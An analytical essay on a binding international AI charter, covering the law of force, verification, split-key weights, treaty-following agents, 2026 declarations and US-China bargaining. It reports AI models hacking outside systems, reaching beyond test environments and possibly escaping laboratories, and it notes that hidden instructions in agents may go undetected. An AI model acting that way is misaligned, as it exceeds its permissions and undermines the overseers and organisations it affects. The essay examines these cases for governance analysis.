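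The UN Charter is much stricter. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require a state to act early. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is clearly imminent. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce something dangerous in six months would rarely meet that test. The run would also be hard to call an attack if the developer intended no harm.

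In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The best legal support for MIRI's position may be the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. But the court was discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and it did not say that a state may strike before anyone attacks.

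A new treaty cannot override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. The strongest argument for Article XII of the MIRI treaty is consent. A state may lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and ratifying the treaty might count as an advance invitation. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, but there the members decide together, whereas Article XII leaves the decision to the attacker. Lawyers also disagree about whether advance consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack. A state that never joined has given no consent, so attacking it would almost certainly be unlawful without the Security Council's approval, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

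A cyberattack may also count as a use of force. Many lawyers would say that Stuxnet did, because the program, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, physically destroyed Iranian centrifuges. An operation that only interrupted a training run might be lawful as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes in response to another state's breach. But a country outside the treaty would not breach it by training a model, so this justification would be weakest against the countries that inspectors could not visit.

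The draft presumes that unauthorised developers are aiming at superintelligence, which makes Article XII broader than it looks. On paper, a university that exceeded the training limit by 10% could give a state grounds for a Protective Action. Bombing the university would be grossly disproportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge that. A charter should require evidence of actual danger before anyone uses force, rather than rely on the presumption.

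Scher and colleagues reply that states will use force against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty says, and that spelling out the conditions for using force improves deterrence and makes abuse less likely. The UN Charter would probably not stop governments that were convinced a data centre was about to produce something that would kill everyone. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to enforce the rules. That is easier to believe when the country breaking the rules is small than when it is a nuclear power, because striking a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

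Force might not work. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for months inspectors could not confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Model weights would be easier to move than uranium, and a government that expected an air strike would keep copies elsewhere. An attack could stop a training run in progress, but it would be a poor way to destroy a finished model.

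### Trade exclusion, shutdown switches and split weights

Forethought would rely more on countries' interest in keeping access to AI, since a country that lost its good standing would also lose all AI-related trade.

The draft's high training threshold makes cheating easier to detect. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need almost eight months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and satellites could spot a cluster of that size. The draft requires non-members to comply "verifiably", but it creates no inspectorate to check them.

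Losing access to the best AI would be a heavy penalty for a country that depended on it. It would matter less to China, which has its own developers and might use the exclusion to recruit customers. Because the penalty is all or nothing, a government under it would also have little reason to obey the remaining rules. A charter would do better to withdraw benefits in steps and state how a country could regain them. The draft lists no penalties for members, and the United States might be able to veto any that the other members proposed.

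The shutdown switches and split weights mainly protect against a US attempt to take over the project. Forethought doesn't specify whether the leader of one founding country could shut down the data centres alone. If so, a mistake or a hacked account in any of the nine countries could stop the whole project. If each country had a 1% chance of causing a false shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 9%. Requiring all nine to agree would make the switch useless against any of them, since each could block a shutdown. Requiring three might be a sensible compromise.

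A shutdown switch also needs to work when the host doesn't want it to. If American soldiers controlled a data centre in Texas, they could cut the cable that carried the shutdown signal. A safer design would let the chips run only while they kept receiving fresh permission from enough of the founders, so cutting the cable would stop the chips. This would require chips that a government could not alter even with physical control of them, and nobody has built such chips yet.

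Splitting the weights is better understood, because the project could encrypt them and divide the key. The mathematics is easiest to see with three founders, any two of whom can unlock the weights. Suppose the key is the number 7. The project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for example

y = 7 + 3x,

and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One founder alone has a single point, and lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. For six of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and a type of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

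The United States would then need five other founders to unlock a stored model. Any four founders could block this by refusing, and if four lost their parts of the key, the key would be gone for good. Since encryption does little to protect a running model, split keys would be most useful for a finished model that members had decided not to release.

Forethought lists the switches and the split weights in its table of proposals, but the draft treaty in the appendix mentions neither. A government that ratified that treaty would have no legal right to a switch or a part of the key.

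### AI agents that follow treaties

Another proposal would build compliance into AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. States would write an "AI-guiding treaty" for the agents to follow, possibly with its own tribunal and rules of interpretation. Such an agent would refuse a general's order to plan a cyberattack on another member's power grid if the treaty forbade it.

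If AI agents were designed to follow a treaty, other states would only need to know that the agents really did so. They would not have to watch everything the agents did, which might reveal military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that this approach could also make promises to share benefits more credible and stop AI agents from looking for loopholes.

Suppose an official asked an AI agent to get around the MIRI draft's limit on post-training by splitting one large run into ten smaller ones. An agent that considered only the draft's wording might agree. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose as well as its wording, and an agent that did so should probably refuse. But two governments could disagree in good faith about the purpose, and each might train its agents on its own interpretation. A shared tribunal could settle the disagreement if both governments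 then updated their agents.

Verification is the larger difficulty. An inspector would have to confirm that a model would follow the treaty in untested situations, and that the government was actually using the model the inspector had examined. Existing tests cannot reliably rule out a hidden instruction to ignore the treaty in a crisis. A government could also deploy a thousand agents that follow the treaty while keeping one that doesn't for secret work. The proposal concentrates on agents that states deploy, so it would not yet cover a company's agents.

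Treaty-following agents might be useful alongside inspections. They would help most against accidental breaches and officials who broke the rules without their government's knowledge. They would help much less against a government that had decided to cheat, since it would choose which agents to run.

### Enforcing rights, competition and sharing

Most of these tools exist to stop training and are poorly suited to enforcing the other parts of a charter. An inspector who counted every chip in a data centre would not learn that a police force was using them to track journalists. Finding that out would require access to the system's records, a whistleblower, or a complaint from someone who had been harmed. The MIRI draft's protection for whistleblowers could easily cover such abuses if the charter widened its list of violations. Treaty-following agents might also help by refusing to search a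 population's messages without a judge's approval.

The chip register could also be useful against monopolies. It would record where nearly all of the world's large AI clusters were. If it also named their owners, a competition authority could calculate each company's share of the world's AI computing power and act before one company dominated the market. MIRI's technical body must keep commercial secrets confidential, so the charter would have to give competition authorities access to the register. The register would not cover unfair contracts or hidden discoveries, so auditors would have to look for those in company files.

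Cutting off trade would be a poor way to enforce sharing. If an American company refused to supply Ghana with medicines, banning trade in the company's products would leave Ghana with even less. Shutting down the company's model would punish every hospital that used it. Money is a better lever, because a company can pay for withholding a discovery in a way that nobody can pay for causing a catastrophe. If G is what the company gains by cheating and p is the chance that it gets caught, the fine F has to satisfy

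p × F > G.

If hiding a battery design were worth $10 billion to a company and the company had a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would need to exceed $50 billion to deter it. If better auditing raised the chance of being caught to 50%, a fine of just over $20 billion would be enough. Rewards for informers could also raise that chance. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country, but that objection is weaker when the informer reports an employer for hiding a battery design.

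A company's own government would have to collect the fine, and might not want to. The World Trade Organization usually handles this problem by letting the injured country retaliate up to the value of its loss. In 2007 it allowed Antigua, which had won a dispute with the United States over online gambling, to ignore American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. Antigua never made real use of this right, and the United States did not change its law to comply. Antigua's market was too small to worry American companies. A charter could give a country like Ghana a stronger version of the same right. If an operator withheld a discovery it owed to the public, factories in every member state could copy its products until it complied.

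## What governments have agreed, and whether a binding charter is feasible

No government has agreed to let foreign inspectors count its AI chips. Governments and companies signed several declarations on advanced AI in 2026, but none is legally binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention will bind its parties once it enters into force, but it does not regulate most frontier research.

### The texts of 2026

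Finland and Norway led the broadest declaration. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its signatories on 21 September as the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The list remained open, and some later counts are slightly higher.

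The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They don't name the thresholds, and crossing one would lead states to meet but wouldn't halt development. Testing would be mandatory only where a legislature required it, and most leading developers are in countries that didn't sign.

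The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India all stayed out, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). All six had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which required much less of them.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the Accord covers today's frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers. Trump called the Accord morally binding,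 but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Under the deadlines the companies accepted, each has to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also report to the company's own board, so a foreign government might never hear about a failed audit.

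The Accord commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Doing so could expose them to more lawsuits like the one over slowing down. Andrew Ferguson, the competition regulator who was suspicious of an antitrust exemption, is a vice-chair of the White House task force that oversees the Accord. His involvement may reassure the companies, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

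The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six state signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed. The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models.

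The Paris Call's signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires very little in a country without such standards. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

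### The United Nations, Britain and China

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules or carry out inspections. The panel has 40 experts who assess the evidence, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society, and its first meeting was planned for two days in Geneva in July (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

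In September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He noted that Cold War rivals had recognised a common interest in managing nuclear danger (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). On 23 November he asked countries to develop the framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

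UN Secretary-General António Guterres will leave office in December, before this work is finished. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of his successor critical. The Security Council nominates the Secretary-General, so the United States or China can veto a candidate who seems too eager to regulate its companies.

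Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes all six powers that stayed out of the Finnish and Norwegian Call, which makes it a promising place to negotiate. But the G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September.

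China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. It would help poorer countries build and use AI and would coordinate rules and standards. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports human control of AI, privacy and testing based on level of risk. It opposes using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, an objection that applies most obviously to American limits on chip exports. China has not proposed a cap on training or foreign inspections of its laboratories.

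The table compares these texts and plans with the elements of a charter. A dash means a text does not address that element, and "open" means nobody has drafted that part of a plan.

| Text or plan | Limits on development | Individual rights | Anti-monopoly rules | Sharing | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian Call | Tests before release; a meeting at thresholds | International law in general | — | Expertise and evaluation for every region | Independent tests; perhaps an institution | — |
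| White House Accord | Companies' own controls | — | — | — | Auditors who report to the board | — |
| Paris Call | Standards of national authorities | General duty to protect citizens | General aim of wide availability | Test results and methods | Independent evaluation | Oversight by national authorities |
| UN panel and Dialogue | — | On the agenda | — | Help with skills on the agenda | Scientific assessments | — |
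| Guterres's framework | Open | Open | Open | Information about safety risks | Independent oversight | Open |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight | Open | Open | Beneficial use | Disclosure and independent checks | Open |
| China's proposals | Human control in principle | Privacy in principle | Opposition to monopolies that hold countries back | Help for poorer countries | Risk tests in principle | — |

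Penalties and anti-monopoly rules have the fewest entries in the table. The texts mention rights only in general terms, and nobody could bring a complaint under any of them. No text sets a figure above which training must stop. Sharing has more entries, but most concern expertise or safety information, and none gives a country a claim to discoveries or profits.

### The American and Chinese positions

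Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), agrees on the main point and adds that he dismissed warnings about AI by comparing them to warnings about climate change.

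A day later Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Two of America's leading AI companies were asking for a mild version of what their president had just refused. Amodei signed the White House Accord the following week but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord leaves room for later laws, but the United States will not ratify a charter while Trump holds this position, and its next president will not take office until January 2029.

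American and Chinese leaders have reached one narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. More recent contacts have been less friendly. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distilling American models as a standard technique, Reuters reported. Trump was to meet Xi in New York days after his UN speech, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Neither country has joined the Finnish and Norwegian Call or the Paris Call.

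A cap on training would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. American companies have better access to advanced chips, and a cap like MIRI's would stop them from using those chips for the training runs where that advantage matters most. China can more easily support an organisation that spreads AI to poorer countries, because this would not seriously restrict Chinese laboratories. Its support for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

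### Would rivals keep an agreement?

The most common objection to a charter is that neither the United States nor China would stop while the other might be racing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is still the rational choice for each state. Whether that is right depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes the race to be.

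Suppose both powers have agreed to stop, and one is thinking of continuing in secret. Let W be what it gains by winning, R what it gains if both keep the agreement, L what it loses in a catastrophe, and q the chance that its secret project causes one. If the other side is complying, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − q)W − qL < R.

With made-up values of W = 100, R = 60 and L = 300, cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying once q is above 10%. A government that estimated q at 2% would expect a payoff of 92 from cheating and 60 from complying, so it would cheat. If Trump thinks AI warnings are as exaggerated as he thinks climate warnings are, his refusal is rational given that belief. An argument about rationality won't change his mind unless he also comes to believe the risk is larger.

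Inspections can partly replace fear of the danger as a reason to comply. If inspectors had a probability d of catching the project in time, and a government that was caught got nothing, the 2% government would expect (1 − d) × 92 from cheating. It would do better to comply once d was above about 35%. So even quite imperfect verification could sustain an agreement between governments that disagree about the danger. Verification has to cover both sides, though, because a government that expects the other to cheat gains little by restraining itself.

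Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to earlier successes in governing global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, under international inspection, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons.

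The ban on chemical weapons is an encouraging precedent for inspections, but less so for governments' willingness to restrict AI. Most of their generals no longer thought chemical weapons very useful by the time governments banned them, whereas governments expect AI to bring growth, scientific discoveries and military power. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the strongest states accepted limits on their arsenals but did not give them up.

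### Slow treaties and sudden crises

Treaties usually take years to agree. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before states signed it in 1993, and it took effect four years later. An AI charter that took as long would arrive in the 2040s. Governments can move much faster after a disaster or near-disaster. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks of talks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention requiring states to report such accidents was in force by late October.

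Both of those treaties were modest. The test ban still allowed underground explosions, so it didn't need inspectors on the ground, and the Chernobyl convention only requires states to share information. They suggest that a crisis can produce a short agreement on something negotiators already understand, but fifteen articles on chips, research and the use of force would be far more ambitious.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Events in 2026 tested this on a small scale. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed models that had reached beyond their test environments. Declarations followed within weeks, but no treaty did. Perhaps the incidents did too little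 damage to change minds. A larger crisis might also drive governments apart, as in 1957, when the Soviet launch of the first satellite led the United States to spend heavily on catching up.

The bigger problem is that a crisis might leave copies of a dangerous model behind. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) answers the objection that nobody can verify software by arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for today's largest training runs, but much less so for a copy of a finished model on a hidden server. If governments wait for a crisis to make a treaty politically possible, the treaty may be much harder to enforce.

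### Whom a treaty would serve

Figueroa (2025) argues in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that treaties put duties on states, while much of the power lies with a few corporations, which often have more resources than the countries where they operate. A company can have its data labelled in one country, test its algorithms in another and sell the product in several more. Poorer states find it hard to enforce rules against the company at the top of the supply chain, as in the case of Kenyan content moderators who worked on OpenAI's systems through an outside firm. Figueroa expects international law to be only part of the solution.

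The criticism is convincing for individual rights, because victims usually depend on their own state to act. It is less convincing for limits on training. Only a few countries make advanced chips or host the largest clusters, and those countries have capable regulators, so enforcement would not depend on Kenya's ability to supervise OpenAI.

In a speech to the Human Rights Council, UN human rights chief Volker Türk objected to so few men having nearly unchecked control of AI and asked states to agree on international red lines, according to Stanciuc (2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

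A treaty could also entrench the strongest states, since the two main drafts give most of the votes to one or two of them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build a frontier open-source model together, 정 reports. No foreign government could switch such a model off. But once its weights were published, no later charter could control it either, and the MIRI draft would prohibit the project from training it at all.

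### National laws and company standards

Some people want countries to pass their own laws without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre wants every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous work, particularly AI that improves itself. Companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market. A parliament could pass such a law next year, and a law in a large market such as the European Union could influence companies elsewhere.

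xAI's Grok shows the limits of this approach. After people used it to make sexualised deepfakes, governments in major jurisdictions responded within days. xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal, as Just Security describes. Partial compliance still helped people in those places. With a dangerous training run, a country's law gives almost no protection unless it applies where the computers are. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use also has nothing to lose from exclusion, at least until it wants to sell something.

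The White House prefers company standards. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, and the chair of his task force, Jay Clayton, may let them establish a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Self-regulation has respectable precedents. American brokers fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares the results. Both bodies are backed by a government regulator that can put a company out of business, but the Accord has no equivalent.

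On the Accord's first day, while the companies were preparing to sign it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Under the Accord, such a warning might now reach an independent board committee, which would be an improvement, although the committee would still belong to the company whose product it was judging. Türk had already called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter that month, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

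Company standards and a treaty are compatible. An inspectorate would need working tests and people who know how to run them, and the Accord might produce some of both.

### Campaigns and lawyers

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, they have agreed on none. The call's supporters include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. ControlAI, which Miotti founded, has concentrated on legislators, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also called for a ban.

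These campaigns have been better at gathering signatures than at changing governments' positions, but they probably make it easier for a leader to sign an agreement. This matters less in China, where the government does not have to win elections.

Koh and Walton think that warnings from AI companies' own leaders make international legal work urgent. During the pandemic, Harold Koh and other experts tried to get around stalled diplomacy by forming the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 leading lawyers signed each statement. Harvard Law School reports that the group also plans to address AI.

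Such statements are not binding, though a government or court may rely on them later. They could clarify, for example, what a state owes its neighbours when a company on its territory loses control of an AI agent and the agent attacks their hospitals. They could supplement a charter but not replace one, because existing law contains no FLOP limit or right of inspection for them to clarify.

### Starting small

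A charter could begin with the states that want one. Canada and a group of smaller countries did this with landmines. They negotiated a ban outside the UN in little more than a year and opened it for signature in December 1997. Most of the world joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared Russia. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have also signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call.

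A ban on superintelligence fails if one country outside it builds the technology, whereas a partial ban on landmines still saves lives wherever it applies. A coalition of willing countries is therefore much better suited to sharing test results, protecting rights and pooling benefits than to imposing a ban. It might also have some leverage over outsiders. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, has signed both the Call and the Paris Call, so the coalition could in principle supply only factories that accept monitoring. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States could block their export or retaliate in other ways.

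Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and let other states join them. They expect the parts of their draft to end up in separate agreements, so the two countries could register their chips before agreeing to stop any training. Each could then check the other's declarations against its own satellite images and sales records. They would discover any mismatch before either had given up anything important.

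A staged approach would weaken a fixed cap, because developers keep improving their algorithms between stages. If the register came two years before the cap, and the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would by then allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI thinks more likely, the equivalent would be 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The negotiators would have to lower the cap to make up for the delay, and companies would have two more years of investment to defend.

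Under a conditional treaty, states would sign early but stop AI development only if AI became too dangerous. TIME published the case for one in 2024, when many people thought a global pause was politically unpalatable because AGI might still be far off. That reason for preferring a conditional treaty has weakened as AI has advanced, but a government that doubts the danger would still find one easier to sign, because it expects never to have to stop. The dispute would come later, if tests indicated that AI had become too dangerous and that government had to decide whether to accept the results.

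Governments may find it easiest to agree on reporting accidents. The Finnish and Norwegian Call, the Paris Call, Guterres's proposal and the plan for Manchester all include sharing information about incidents or safety risks, and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for better disclosure. A duty to report would not slow anyone down, so it avoids Trump's main stated objection, though he might still reject it as international control. The Chernobyl convention shows that states can agree to such a duty quickly, but they did so only after the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the accident for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory may be harder for other countries to detect than radiation.
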